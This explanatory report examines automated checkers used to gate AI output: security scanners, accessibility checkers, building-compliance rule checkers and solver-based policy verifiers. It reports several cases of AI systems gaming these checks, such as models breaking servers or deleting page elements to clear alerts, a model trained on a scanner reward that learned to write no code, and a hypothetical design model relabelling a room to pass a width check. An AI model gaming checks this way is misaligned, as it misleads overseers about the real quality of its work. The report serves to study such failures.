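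CodeQL had a recall of 0.34 and a precision of 0.67, and Semgrep had a recall of 0.54 and a precision of 0.52. *Recall* is the share of vulnerable samples that the scanner flags, or one minus the miss rate. *Precision* is the share of flagged samples that are vulnerable. The table shows what would happen to 1,000 such samples at these rates if a gate rejected everything the scanner flagged. Its counts are calculated from the rates, not taken from the paper.

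| Gate | Vulnerable: rejected / accepted | Sound: rejected / accepted | Vulnerable share of accepted samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 / 390 | 0 / 610 | 39% |
| CodeQL | 133 / 257 | 65 / 545 | 32% |
| Semgrep | 211 / 179 | 194 / 416 | 30% |
| Both must pass it | 226 / 164 | 223 / 387 | 30% |

CodeQL lowers the residual flaw rate by only seven percentage points. Semgrep does slightly better but rejects almost a third of the sound samples. Using both adds little, because Semgrep also flags 117 of the 133 vulnerable samples that CodeQL flags.

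Semgrep agreed with the reviewers far more closely on the overall share of secure samples than on individual samples. It passed 60% of the samples, and the reviewers judged 61% secure. These totals are close only because Semgrep accepted 179 vulnerable samples and rejected 194 secure ones, so its errors nearly cancelled out. This matters for research because many studies use scanners to measure how secure a model's code is. Of the nine 2025 studies of AI code generation that Firouzi and Ghafari surveyed, four relied on scanners without manual inspection.

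The reviewers looked only for the weakness that each task was meant to invite, so some samples they judged sound may have other flaws, and some apparent false alarms may be correct. But ordinary programming tasks would probably produce fewer vulnerable samples than these did. The paper's figures are also not fully consistent. It reports that CodeQL agreed with the reviewers on 61% of samples and Semgrep on 65%, but its recall and precision figures imply about 68% for CodeQL and 63% for Semgrep.

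Both scanners missed a subtle flaw in code that GPT-4o wrote to redirect visitors only to example.com. The code checked the address against a text pattern, but an address such as `https://example.com@evil.com` may still pass. Browsers treat everything before the @ as a user name and go to evil.com. To catch the flaw, a scanner would have had to detect that the existing check was inadequate.

In *Beyond Static Guarantees*, Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026) attacked code that security scanners had already passed. Of 1,355 Python files from security datasets, 654 produced no alert from either Bandit or Semgrep. An AI agent suggested possible weaknesses in these files, and a second agent tried to exploit them in an isolated environment. The second agent succeeded, fully or partly, on 95 of the 654 files (14.5%). It often confirmed some types of weakness that neither scanner ever flagged, including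 predictable random numbers used for security and password hashing that is too fast to resist guessing.

The 14.5% is lower than the 30% calculated for Semgrep, but the two figures measure different things. A reviewer can label code vulnerable after reading it, whereas the agents had to suspect a flaw and then demonstrate it, so they probably missed some. They may also have counted some flaws that weren't real, since the same small model, GPT-5.4-nano, suggested the flaws, wrote the attacks and judged whether the attacks had worked. The datasets include deliberately risky code, so neither figure applies directly to everyday software.

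Scanners do better when they search only for a known weakness. Yu and colleagues used working exploits to test CodeQL and another analyser, Joern, on 28,984 functional programs, running only the queries for each task's known weakness. Recall rose to 0.60 and precision to 0.87, although the tools still flagged 27% of the programs that resisted the exploit. By the odds formula given earlier, a pass in this test cuts the odds of an exploitable flaw by nearly half, compared with about a quarter for CodeQL and a third for Semgrep in the manual review. An ordinary gate can't narrow its search this way, because nobody knows in advance which weakness a new program contains.

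### Why benchmarks give such different answers

Lunghi and colleagues show that measured recall depends strongly on the choice of tasks. Three models wrote Python programs for three benchmarks, and a program counted as flagged if Semgrep or Bandit raised any alert. The reference judgements did not depend on the scanners. SecEvalPlus uses security tests, BaxBench attacks a running server with exploits, and for RiskyPy a language model judged whether each program was secure. The table covers the working programs by DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the strongest of the three models. The last two columns were calculated from the published percentages.

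| Benchmark | Insecure programs | Insecure programs flagged | Secure programs flagged | Insecure share of unflagged programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus | 62% | 4.2% | 2.3% | 61% |
| BaxBench | 41% | 32.4% | 36% | 42% |
| RiskyPy | 45.5% | 93.8% | 86% | 27% |

On SecEvalPlus, the scanners flagged at most 5.6% of the insecure programs written by any of the three models. Many of the weaknesses it targets have no recognisable pattern in the code, so a gate that relied on these scanners would block very few of the insecure programs.

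The scanners have high recall on RiskyPy because its developers kept a task only if Bandit or Semgrep had flagged a model's solution to it. The scanners therefore flag nearly everything, including 86% of the secure programs. A gate that rejected every flagged program would reduce the share of insecure programs to 27%, but only about one program in ten would pass.

In BaxBench, the scanners raised an alert on 32.4% of exploitable applications, whether or not the alert concerned the exploited flaw. They flagged secure applications slightly more often, so a pass gave no evidence of security. One Semgrep rule, which produced the most frequent alert, explains this result. BaxBench requires each server to listen on the address 0.0.0.0 so that it accepts connections from other machines. The rule flags this setting because it can expose a server by accident, but the alert is unrelated to the flaw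 the exploit uses.

The recall of 0.34 to 0.60 in the other two studies also depends on their tasks. Lunghi and colleagues used untuned Semgrep rules and did not test CodeQL, which might have found more vulnerabilities because it traces data through the code.

### Fewer alerts and better security

A gate can send its alerts back to the model that wrote the code. In Steering, one of the methods Lunghi and colleagues tested, Semgrep checks the program after every line. When it raises an alert, the system deletes the flagged line and everything after it, adds the alert and a recommendation to the prompt, and lets the model continue. The prompt includes an instruction to follow the recommendation only if it doesn't conflict with the task.

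On BaxBench, the models often followed the rule about 0.0.0.0 anyway. The rule raised an alert in 83 cases where the model had solved the task without Steering, and the models removed the required setting in 79 of those cases. They typically switched the server to an address reachable only from its own machine, which cut the server off from its users.

The damage can look like an improvement in security. With Steering, the share of DeepSeek's applications that worked fell from 65.9% to 48.0%, and the share that both worked and resisted attack fell from 38.9% to 28.6%. The share that the exploits broke also fell, from 32.1% to 22.2%, partly because the exploits could no longer reach some of the servers.

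Human developers often ignore false alarms, which leaves the code intact. The models did not follow every alert either. When a rule flagged web requests to addresses computed at runtime, which many RiskyPy tasks require, DeepSeek kept the requests in 53.4% of cases. Because telling the models to put the task first did not work reliably, Lunghi and colleagues recommend filtering out alerts that conflict with the specification before the model receives them.

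Even where alerts match the tasks well, clearing them is a poor measure of security. On RiskyPy, the study tested four ways of passing alerts to each of the three models and compared each combination with unguided code, making 12 comparisons. The share of programs that worked and raised no alert increased significantly in all 12, by 12.3 to 48.4 percentage points. The share that worked and that the independent judge considered secure increased significantly in only two, both with DeepSeek, by 13.7 and 11.9 points. In seven of the other ten, the estimated change was negative.

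This happens partly because many alerts are false. The judge considered 39–52% of the flagged working programs secure, so clearing their alerts could not make them safer. In other cases the model removed the flagged pattern but left the program insecure, or broke a program that had been sound. In an extreme case, Liu and colleagues used a scanner's verdict as a training reward, and their model learned to write no code, which always counts as secure.

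The judge is imperfect. Two experts who labelled 50 of the programs agreed with each other on only 66%, and the judge agreed with one on 74% and the other on 72%. With only 73 tasks, the study could easily have missed small gains. Still, even in the successful case of Steering with DeepSeek, the alert-based measure rose by 47.0 points and the independent one by 11.9. DeepSeek gained nearly as much, 11.0 points, when it criticised and revised its own code without a scanner.

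Alerts were most useful when the repair was small. One rule flags Python's standard XML parser, which can usually be replaced with a safer version by changing little more than a name. Across the three benchmarks, Steering on this rule led DeepSeek to a secure, working program in 30 of 99 cases and broke only 2. Another rule flags `eval`, a function that runs text as code, and removing it usually means restructuring the surrounding program. DeepSeek managed this in 21 of 33 cases and broke none, but the older Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in 2 of 63 and broke 23.

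## Accessibility checkers and AI-built web pages

Blind people often use a screen reader, a program that turns a page's text and structure into speech. Many people who cannot use a mouse move between links and buttons with the Tab key. W3C's Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) set out what a page must provide to work for these users. Version 2.2 contains 86 *success criteria*, testable statements that are each assigned level A, AA or AAA. Laws usually require levels A and AA, which include 55 of the 86 criteria. The US rules for federal agencies, known as Section 508, adopt WCAG 2.0 at these two levels, and the European standard EN 301 549 adopts version 2.1.

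### What a checker reads from a page

Two widely used checkers are axe-core, from the company Deque, and WAVE, from the accessibility group WebAIM. Such checkers read the tree of elements that a browser builds from a page's code, along with properties such as colours and text sizes.

Some criteria, such as contrast, suit this method well. The checker computes (*L*₁ + 0.05) / (*L*₂ + 0.05), where *L*₁ is the luminance of the lighter colour and *L*₂ that of the darker one, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Level AA requires a ratio of at least 4.5 for ordinary text. *A11YRepair* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows IBM's checker finding 12-pixel text with a ratio of 1.42 on the home page of Ant Design, a popular toolkit for building web interfaces.

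Other criteria depend on meaning. Suppose a health site shows a photograph of a woman reading the label on a vitamin box. The code `<img src="woman.jpg">` gives a screen reader nothing to speak, and a checker reports the missing text alternative. *AccessGuru* (Fathallah, Hernández and Staab, 2025) describes another common fault, the generic alternative `alt="image"`. WCAG requires text that serves the same purpose as the image, but axe-core can confirm only that the text exists, so `alt="image"` passes. `alt="Man posting a letter"` would pass too. A list of forbidden words such as "image" could catch the generic alternative, but not the inaccurate description.

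### Why coverage figures conflict

WAVE covers 13 of the 86 criteria, or 15%, according to a count by He and colleagues cited in *InterA11y* (Zhong, Mallavarapu and colleagues, 2026). The same paper cites Fischer and colleagues' finding that widely used checkers together cover about one sixth. Deque's *Automated Accessibility Coverage Report*, by contrast, puts automated coverage at 57%.

These figures measure different things. Deque counted each occurrence of a fault separately and calculated the share that automated tests had found among nearly 300,000 issues from first-time audits of its customers' sites. A few faults, such as low contrast, recur many times on a page, so a checker that tests few criteria can still find most of the occurrences.

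Suppose a standard has ten criteria and a checker tests two of them, contrast and whether images have text alternatives. An audit of a real site finds 100 barriers, of which 60 are low contrast, 20 are missing text alternatives, and 20 fall under the other eight criteria. The checker tests 20% of the criteria but finds 80% of the barriers. A tester then builds a page with five barriers under each criterion. Two of the five image barriers are text alternatives that describe the image wrongly, which the checker misses because it only tests whether a text alternative exists. It therefore finds 8 of the 50 barriers, or 16%.

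The UK Government Digital Service's 2017 article *What we found when we tested tools on the world's least-accessible webpage* describes a test of accessibility checkers on a page with more than 140 deliberate failures of many kinds. The best checker reported about 40% of them and the weakest fewer than 20%. Nearly 30% were missed by every checker. These percentages depend on which failures the team chose to plant, and a page built out of failures is a poor test of how often checkers wrongly reject accessible content.

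In 2026, Zhong and colleagues also used planted barriers, and added examples without barriers. Their 682 small test cases, 316 of them with a barrier, cover ten criteria that often need a human tester. The best possible combination of rules from 11 checkers, fitted to these same cases, found only 33.5% of the barriers, and 30.3% of its alerts were wrong. Among the individual checkers, only axe-core raised no false alarms.

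When a checker is used to pass or fail pages, the choice of denominator matters most after repairs begin. If Deque's 57% detection rate held for a site with 100 barriers, a developer could fix all 57 that the checker reports and get a clean result with 43 barriers left. A detection rate measured on ordinary, unrepaired sites therefore overstates how reliable a pass is for pages built by a model that has learned to satisfy the checker.

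Deque's figure is also limited because it counts only the issues that Deque's own audits found, and because Deque sells accessibility tools. The counts by criterion can understate coverage, because they give a rarely relevant AAA criterion the same weight as contrast. If all 13 of WAVE's criteria belong to levels A and AA, WAVE covers 24% of the criteria that laws usually require.

### Agents that operate the page

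A checker that scans a page without interacting with it will miss faults that appear only in use. For example, a payment form may show "Card number missing" in red after the customer presses a button, but the page may fail to pass that message to a screen reader. The checker misses this fault because the message doesn't appear until the button is pressed.

Zhong and colleagues built InterA11y, a system that lets a language model operate a web page. Its 46 tools inspect and measure elements, press keys, follow the focus from one control to the next, and record what a simulated screen reader would announce. The model also receives 35 written rules, each covering how to judge one aspect of a criterion and what evidence to collect.

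The final test used 197 elements from 54 real pages. An accessibility expert and one of the researchers judged each element against one criterion, and a second expert settled their disagreements. They found barriers in 107 elements. The table shows roughly how a gate would have treated all 197 elements, based on the published averages over four recent models. AgentLab and Browser Use, two general-purpose web agents, received the same written rules and were tested with and without InterA11y's tools.

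| Checker | Elements with a barrier: rejected / accepted | Sound elements: rejected / accepted | Share of accepted elements with a barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 / 107 | 0 / 90 | 54% |
| AgentLab | 24 / 83 | 7 / 83 | 50% |
| AgentLab with the tools | 48 / 59 | 6 / 84 | 41% |
| Browser Use | 39 / 68 | 12 / 78 | 47% |
| Browser Use with the tools | 45 / 62 | 9 / 81 | 43% |
| InterA11y | 85 / 22 | 6 / 84 | 21% |

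General agents can click and type, but they barely improved on having no checker. InterA11y did much better, and its results varied little between models. It found 76.6–84.1% of the barriers, and 5.7–7.8% of its alerts were wrong.

InterA11y's gains are smallest where operating the page should matter most. It found nearly all the faults in text alternatives and link texts, many of which can be detected without interacting with the page. It found 50% of the barriers involving cues and feedback, such as error messages, while existing checkers found almost none. For keyboard and focus barriers, it found 52.7%, compared with 42.9% for rules from two existing checkers, though a quarter of those rules' alerts were wrong.

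An experiment on the 682 small cases measured the effects of written rules and of tools for operating the page separately. Adding the rules to an earlier language-model checker raised the share of barriers found from 31.0% to 64.2%. In the full design, letting the model use the tools cut the share of wrong alerts from 26.7% to 9.4%. It also raised the share of barriers found from 69.6% to 76.4%, but that difference could be due to chance. Most of the increase in barriers found therefore came from writing down more of the standard, while operating the page mainly prevented false alarms. Zhong and colleagues developed the system on these same cases, so the absolute figures are less reliable than those from the real pages.

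InterA11y covers ten of the 86 criteria. The real pages were saved copies, without logins or server functions, so the test left out many of the forms where a missed error message would do the most harm. An average case took 109 seconds and, with the cheapest model, cost about one cent.

### Barriers outside the guidelines

Even a checker that covered all of WCAG would find only the barriers that WCAG describes. In *Guidelines Are Only Half of the Story*, Power, Freire and colleagues (2012) asked 32 blind people to carry out tasks on 16 websites and recorded 1,383 instances of problems. The WCAG 2.0 success criteria covered 50.4% of them. For these covered problems, the study reports that 16.7% of websites had applied a recommended technique and the problem remained.

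A shop's website can meet every accessibility criterion and still lose blind customers. Suppose the shop puts its delivery charge on a page where no customer would look for it. A sighted customer can skim a few pages to find the charge, but a blind customer may have to listen to each page in turn.

If WCAG covered half of users' problems and a checker found 57% of the WCAG failures, the losses would multiply, and the checker would find about 29% of the problems. This is only an illustration, since the two figures come from different sites and count different things.

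W3C has since extended the guidelines, adding 17 criteria in version 2.1 (2018) and nine in version 2.2 (2023), which also removed one, so the 50.4% does not describe the current version. One criterion from 2018 requires pages to make status messages, such as "5 results found", available to screen readers without moving the user's place on the page. Before 2018, the standard may not have covered an unannounced message. Such a message now violates the standard, but most checkers don't detect it, so the gap is now in their encoded rules.

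The study also doesn't cover people with other disabilities. W3C publishes separate advice on making pages usable for people with cognitive and learning disabilities, such as letting users undo an action and avoiding long blocks of unbroken text, and a page can conform to WCAG without following all of it. *Large Language Models for Web Accessibility* (Aljedaani and Mollik, 2026) reviewed 33 studies and found that few dealt with these needs. Text alternatives appeared in 21 of the studies and contrast in 16. The review lists participants with disabilities in only nine, and almost all of these participants were blind or had low vision. Newer research on language models has therefore added little to the evidence from 2012.

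### Pages written and repaired by language models

Most studies of AI-built pages measure accessibility with an automated checker. When the same checker also guided the repairs, a better score mainly shows that the model can satisfy that checker. Similarly, clearing a security scanner's alerts often left code no safer.

In *Human or LLM?*, Suh and Malek (2025) used one accessibility checker to guide revisions and another to score the result. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder rebuilt the interface files of ten open-source websites from summaries of the human-written code, at first without any mention of accessibility. In a method called FeedA11y, a model then used the first checker's rules to report faults, and the code was revised in up to three rounds. The table shows the share of elements that failed, among those that could have.

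| Pages | IBM's checker | QualWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 42.5% | 12.5% |
| GPT-4o, unguided | 34.7% | 10.5% |
| GPT-4o with FeedA11y | 29.2% | 11.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, unguided | 34.8% | 11.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder with FeedA11y | 30.0% | 10.7% |

Both checkers rated the unguided models' pages above the human ones, although their counts of failing elements differed more than threefold. FeedA11y improved GPT-4o's results under IBM's checker but not under QualWeb. The improvement under IBM's checker is fragile, because about two thirds of it comes from one site, the Django project's. The models' advantage over people also depends on what the checkers count. Contrast problems made up 80% of the failures that IBM's checker reported. GPT-4o cut contrast failures by nearly half, but it did worse than people on several labels that tell assistive technology what an element is for.

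*AccessGuru* used axe-core both to guide and to score GPT-4's repairs of missing code and poor layout. If a repair still raised an alert, GPT-4 received a second request. The severity score fell by 84% with this second request and by 72% without it, so part of the gain came from retrying the same test that produced the score. Fathallah and colleagues also inspected the repairs by hand and found that rival methods sometimes cleared alerts by deleting the faulty elements instead of fixing them. One method returned only nine of sixteen elements.

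In the same study, two experienced human annotators reviewed GPT-4's repairs of 55 faults of meaning, such as `alt="image"`, and accepted 53. This is better evidence that the repairs worked, but it covers only faults that a language model had already detected. Fathallah and colleagues did not establish how many the model had missed.

*LLM Based Web Accessibility Repair* (Oyelayo, Abushaqra and colleagues, 2026) also used axe-core to check and score repairs, this time by the model Kimi K2.5. The average number of violations per file fell from about 4.0 to 1.7, and 80.2% of the files improved, but only about a quarter ended with no violations. Roughly 30% of the repairs changed the structure of the page, and some created new faults, such as controls that the Tab key can reach but a screen reader cannot announce.

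Their count of alerts also shows that a checker's rules can go beyond the standard. The most frequent alert by far was for content outside the page's labelled regions, which Deque recommends as good practice but WCAG does not require in this form. Among the 12 most frequent rules, such good-practice rules account for 57% of the flagged elements. A repair tool could therefore greatly improve its score without making a page conform any better to WCAG.

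Repairing one alert at a time can also create conflicts. Huang and colleagues tested a repair agent, GUIRepair, on 250 violations. It resolved 31.5% and caused 5 new ones when it received them all at once, compared with 72.7% and 41 when it received them one at a time. In one example, a model gave an icon two names in separate repairs, so the hidden name no longer matched the visible label. People who control a computer by voice speak the label they see, so the mismatch can stop the command from working.

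Huang and colleagues' system grouped related violations before repairing them. It resolved 76.8% of 8,886 violations that IBM's checker had found in 60 projects, and a checker again measured the improvement. Projects at Google, Microsoft and other companies merged some of its patches, which is evidence that maintainers found those changes acceptable as code, but not that disabled visitors found the pages easier to use.

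### The accessiBe case

Some companies sell automated repair as a route to legal compliance. One of them, accessiBe, advertised that accessWidget, a plug-in that uses AI to alter a customer's pages, could make any website conform to WCAG. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) charged that these claims were false, misleading or unsubstantiated. According to its complaint, accessWidget often failed to make even basic components such as menus, headings, tables and images conform. The FTC also accused the company of presenting paid reviews as independent opinions.

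accessiBe agreed to pay $1 million, and the FTC made the settlement final in April 2025. The order bars the company from claiming that its automated products can make any website conform to WCAG, or keep it conforming as its content changes, unless it has evidence for the claim. A settlement does not measure how often accessWidget failed, and it does not forbid automated repair. It does make the seller responsible for showing that pages meet the guidelines themselves, which a clean report from a checker covering a fraction of the criteria cannot do.

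## Building regulations and AI-assisted building design

Authorities check most designs against the building regulations before construction starts, because a later correction, such as widening a corridor, may mean moving walls. Reviewers have traditionally done this by reading drawings. *Automated compliance checking* uses a program to do part of this work.

The program reads the design from a *building information model* (BIM). Where a drawing shows a door as a few lines, the model stores it as an object with a shape, a position and properties such as width and fire rating. Architects create these models in software such as Autodesk's Revit and often exchange them in an open format called Industry Foundation Classes (IFC). Experts translate clauses of the regulations into executable rules, and can make mistakes in doing so. The program then applies each rule to the relevant objects and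 reports a pass, a fail or missing data.

### The inputs for one corridor

Suppose a building code requires escape corridors to have a clear width of at least 1,200 mm, or 1,500 mm if more than 150 people depend on the corridor. Corridors used only for maintenance may be 900 mm wide. The authority may also accept a narrower corridor if the design is equally safe in some other way.

| Input | How the program obtains it | What can go wrong |
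|---|---|---|
| Wall positions, floor areas, room labels | Reads them from the model | A label is missing or out of date |
| Clear width | Measures the narrowest gap between walls, columns and other obstacles | An obstacle is not in the model |
| Rooms that depend on the corridor | Traces escape routes through the doors | A door is not linked to its rooms |
| Number of people | Divides each room's area by the area the code allows per person | The room has the wrong label |
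| "Used only for maintenance" | Needs a person, unless the model records it | The use changes later |
| "Equally safe" | Needs an expert's judgement | Experts disagree |

One wrong label can change the result of a check. Suppose a corridor is 1,300 mm wide and serves 1,200 m² of offices and an 80 m² meeting room. The code assumes one person per 10 m² of office and one per 2 m² of meeting room, so the corridor serves 120 + 40 = 160 people. For that many people it must be 1,500 mm wide, so it fails. If the architect has labelled the meeting room as an office, a program with the correct rule and correct arithmetic will still count 120 + 8 = 128 people, apply a smaller minimum width and pass the corridor.

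Conditions like these are often far from the sentence that states the requirement. Zhang, Nisbet and colleagues (2023), in *Capabilities of rule representations for automated compliance checking in healthcare buildings*, give the example of a requirement that the escape distance be less than 35 m. The requirement applies only to spaces with more than 60 people, and an exception covers spaces with alternative means of escape. A heading limits it to classrooms and lecture theatres, and the document's title limits it to England and Wales. If a programmer encodes only the 35 m limit, the checker will reject rooms that the rule does not cover.

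### Four classes of rule

Solihin and Eastman (2015), in *Classification of rules for automated BIM rule checking development*, sorted building rules into four classes by what a program needs to check them. The corridor clause involves all four. Class 1 rules need one or a few values that the model states explicitly, such as a room's label. Class 2 rules need simple derived values, such as the number of people in a room. Class 3 rules need an extended data structure, such as a map of rooms and doors on which the program can trace escape routes. Class 4 rules, such as the "equally safe" requirement, need a "proof of solution", in which the code sets a goal and the designer has to show that the design meets it.

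Building codes increasingly set goals instead of dimensions, and some researchers conclude that more of their content will be impossible to check automatically. According to Zhang and colleagues, Solihin and Eastman think this depends on what evidence the authority accepts. For example, a program could confirm that people have enough time to escape in a smoke simulation, but someone would still have to judge whether the simulation's assumptions suit the building.

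In *A Knowledge Representation Approach in BIM Rule Requirement Analysis*, Solihin and Eastman (2016) explain that building rules are often much more complex than their text suggests, because interpreting them fully draws on experts' knowledge. Beach (2023) criticises research that assumes a program can check every requirement by looking up data in a building model.

Soliman-Junior and colleagues studied British hospital regulations and found that up to 53% of the rules can be ambiguous. For example, a rule might require extra space around "special" baths without saying which baths are special or how much space they need. A machine may not be able to check all the remaining rules either, since a precise rule may depend on data that the model lacks.

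Machines can also check some ambiguous rules. In the experience of Zhang and colleagues, rules that people call uncheckable often turn out to be checkable on a closer reading. One such rule requires a small work area to be set back far enough that a staff member standing there doesn't block the corridor. The rule gives no distance, but once an expert supplies the dimensions of a human body, the check is a simple measurement. The share of rules that a machine can check therefore depends partly on how much work experts put into interpreting them. As with accessibility criteria, this share also differs from the share of violations a checker will find.

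### Missing and outdated data

Even a perfectly encoded rule fails if the building model lacks the data the rule needs. *IFC models for (semi)automating common planning checks for building permits* (2020) describes a tool that was developed from the models actually available and extracts the information required by representative regulations. It reports that basic problems in such models often prevent smooth automatic processing.

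The result depends on how the program treats missing information. Under a *closed-world assumption*, it treats anything not recorded in the building model as false. If a regulation requires an adjustable shower seat and the model doesn't include whether the seat adjusts, the seat fails. Zhang and colleagues prefer an *open-world assumption*, under which the result is "unknown" and a person can supply the missing fact.

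A program can detect that a property is missing, such as a seat's entry for "adjustable", but not that an object is missing. If nobody has added a corridor's lockers to the model, the program has no sign that anything is missing, and it passes the corridor.

Outdated data is also hard to detect. *ARCHER* (Anand, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compares four ways to check that a parking bay is at least 2.4 m wide and 4.8 m long. A program can read the recorded dimensions, read them but measure the shape if they are missing, measure the bay's outline on the floor, or fit the smallest rectangle around it. The first two give wrong answers if someone has changed the bay without updating its recorded dimensions. The last two avoid this problem, but the outline method fails when the bay consists only of painted lines, and the rectangle method fails when the bay is skewed. None of the four correctly measures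 the clear width when a column intrudes into the bay.

Anand and colleagues argue that every fixed program will have such blind spots, because architects can model the same layout in unlimited ways and each new measurement method covers only some of them. Their argument does not show how often real designs fall into these blind spots. An authority can make such cases rarer by prescribing how architects must model each kind of object.

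### Three tests of AI-assisted checking

Experts have to encode rules by hand and revise them when regulations change. In Singapore's earlier CORENET project, interpretation alone took up to 30% of the time needed to implement a check. Researchers have therefore begun to use language models to write the rules. ARCHER does this, as do the systems in *Large Language Model-Driven Code Compliance Checking in Building Information Modeling* (Madireddy, Kim and colleagues, 2025) and *Towards an automated AI-based framework for floor plan compliance checks* (Gautam, Acharya and colleagues, 2026). None of the three papers gives a miss rate.

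| Study | Rules and buildings | Reference judgement | What was measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anand and colleagues | Ten rules; test models with 270 labelled elements | Experts' labels | Agreement with the labels |
| Madireddy and colleagues | 12 rules, mostly from the International Residential Code; one house and one office building | None | Whether the generated programs ran |
| Gautam and colleagues | Australian apartment standards; one worked rule and two floor plans | The researchers' own reading of the two plans | No error rate |

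**ARCHER** comes from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority. An expert first writes the logic of a rule in plain language and labels the elements of a training model with the correct verdicts. One AI agent then plans a checking program, a second writes it, and a third runs it on the training model and reports where it disagrees with the expert. The second and third agents repeat their steps until the program matches every label or has gone through 30 rounds. The finished program is ordinary Python code, so it checks buildings without using a language model.

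The program can return five verdicts: pass, fail, not applicable, an alert for faulty modelling, and a request for a manual check. The score is the number of elements on which the program and the expert agree, divided by the number that either labelled. An element the program skips without giving a verdict therefore lowers the score.

ARCHER's average score over the ten rules was 97.6% with GPT-5.5 and 55.6% with GPT-OSS-120B, which an organisation can run on its own hardware. The expert's labelled examples and the division of work among agents were important. When a single agent wrote the program from the rule alone, the average over four models was 46.8%.

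This score treats a missed violation the same as a false alarm. The published figures for GPT-5.5 imply four disagreements: three elements with a wrong or missing verdict, and one that the program labelled but the experts had not. The program therefore missed at most three violations. The paper does not report how many of the 270 elements were violations. If there were 50, the miss rate could be from 0% to 6%.

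The score may also be somewhat too high. It counts only the best version of each program, which the paper's formula picks by its score on the test model. An architect checking a new building has no expert labels for making that choice. The ten rules are also a small sample, since projects in Singapore have to satisfy thousands, and an unusual one. The paper describes them both as derived from real codes of practice and as hypothetical, and one is about placing sofas against walls.

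However, the test was deliberately difficult. One parking bay is long enough but lies on a steep slope, so it looks too short from above. In another case, an underground chamber is too close to a tree, and a program that doesn't treat such chambers as obstacles will miss the violation.

Even a program that agrees with every label can contain decisions that the expert has not noticed. The published program for motorcycle bays requires a width of 1.2 m but subtracts a tolerance of 5 mm, so it passes a bay 1.195 m wide. The tolerance may be sensible, but it favours the designer. An expert who cannot read the code would notice it only if a labelled bay were between 1.195 m and 1.2 m wide.

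In the Revit study, language models wrote programs to run inside Revit. When a program crashed, the model received the error message and tried again. The paper compares eight AI systems on five of the rules by "success rate", the share of attempts that produced a working program. Grok scored highest, at 76.7%. A program that runs can still give wrong verdicts, and no expert independently checked the two buildings. The results therefore do not support the paper's claim that the system improves accuracy.

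Some of the paper's example checks would probably accept designs that break the rules, and others would probably reject designs that comply. For example, the ventilation rule for offices requires 5 cubic feet of air per minute for each person plus 0.06 for each square foot of floor. As described, the program tests only the floor-area requirement. A 1,000-square-foot office with ten people needs 50 + 60 = 110 cubic feet per minute, but the program would accept 60.

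Another program checks the height of every guardrail in the model. The rule requires guardrails on high balconies and similar surfaces, but the program would miss a balcony that has none. A third program applies the minimum width for a required exit to doors in general. It reports nine doors in the house as too narrow, including two that are about 16 inches wide and are almost certainly not exits. Better models have appeared since 2025 and might avoid these mistakes, but a success rate that counts working programs would not show whether they did.

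The floor-plan framework is mostly a proposal. It would extract rooms and dimensions from images of apartment plans, which is useful because many older buildings have no building information model (BIM). In its worked example, a two-bedroom apartment of 80 m² meets a 70 m² minimum, but the sample report records the area as 80 m² in one field and 82 m² in another. Both figures pass, but the same discrepancy could change the verdict for an apartment near the limit.

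Gautam and colleagues also gave two plans to a model that interprets images. It described a labelled plan of a single home fairly well, though it misread some dimensions. On a plan of a whole floor with few labels, it counted 6 apartments instead of 15 and reported one bedroom in each instead of two. The minimum area is 50 m² for a one-bedroom apartment and 70 m² for a two-bedroom apartment, so a two-bedroom apartment of 60 m² would wrongly pass after this mistake.

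An earlier project called High Life may already provide a good reference for judging such a system. Its trained assistants measured 172 Australian apartment buildings by hand and scored them against design standards. The new framework takes its rules from that project, but the paper does not compare the framework's verdicts with the assistants' scores.

Small case studies like these can show that a method works on some rules and can expose particular faults, but they cannot establish a low miss rate. Even if a checker caught all 30 violations in a test, its true miss rate could be 10%, because a checker with that miss rate would catch all 30 about 4% of the time. The uncertainty is greater when the violations come from one or two buildings, since an architect who models one door in an unusual way has probably modelled the others the same way.

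### Permits and the final decision

Permit authorities mainly use automated checks to screen applications. CORENET X is the Singapore government's platform for submitting building projects for approval. Los Angeles adopted plan-checking software after the fires of January 2025 to speed up rebuilding permits. Officials in both places still decide whether to grant the permit. Madireddy and colleagues report that some city permit departments accept compliance reports from SMARTreview, a commercial add-on for Revit. A department that accepts a report as part of an application still makes the decision itself.

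The official's review is worth less if it repeats the program's checks. Applicants who can run the authority's checker themselves will usually fix whatever it reports before they apply, as web developers can with an accessibility checker. The official then has to look beyond the report to find the remaining violations.

AI can produce building designs as well as check them. Madireddy and colleagues describe research in which one system lays out the walls that brace a building against earthquakes and another suggests materials and updates the building model. None of the three studies tested its checker on buildings designed by AI, so even a miss rate measured on human designs might not apply to AI designs.

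An AI that designs a building may also supply the evidence that the checker relies on. Suppose the checker rejects a 1,300 mm corridor because 160 people depend on it, and a design model has to resolve the alert. The model could widen the corridor by 200 mm and lose floor space on both sides, or it could relabel a meeting room as an office, which would lower the count to 128 people and clear the alert without moving a wall. A human architect could do the same, but would be more likely to know that the room was for meetings.

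## Policies and statutes translated into logic

Companies use chatbots to answer questions about refunds, leave and loans, and a wrong answer can promise a customer something the company's policy forbids. To check an answer, a verifier has to compare it with the policy, and both are written in prose. Some verifiers translate both into logic and pass the result to a *solver*, a program that determines whether a set of formulas can all be true at once.

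### From prose to a verdict

Suppose a shop's policy reads "returns within 30 days, except final-sale items". The first translation happens once, when the shop sets up the gate. A language model, ideally with a person checking its work, chooses variables and writes the policy as rules. The variables *days* (since purchase), *finalSale* and *returnable* are enough for this policy.

- If *days* ≤ 30 and not *finalSale*, then *returnable*.
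- If *days* > 30, then not *returnable*.
- If *finalSale*, then not *returnable*.

The second translation happens each time the chatbot answers. A language model turns the exchange into premises, which are assumed facts, and a claim. For example, "You bought the jacket 12 days ago, so you can return it" becomes the premise *days* = 12 and the claim *returnable*.

The solver then looks for values that fit the rules and the premises but make the claim false. If there are none, the claim follows from the policy. The solver also looks for values that fit the rules and the premises and make the claim true. If there are none, the claim contradicts the policy. If both searches find values, the policy doesn't settle whether the claim is true.

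| Chatbot's answer | Can the claim be false? | Can the claim be true? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You bought it 12 days ago and it wasn't on final sale, so you can return it." | No | Yes | Follows |
| "You bought it on final sale 12 days ago, and you can return it." | Yes | No | Contradicts |
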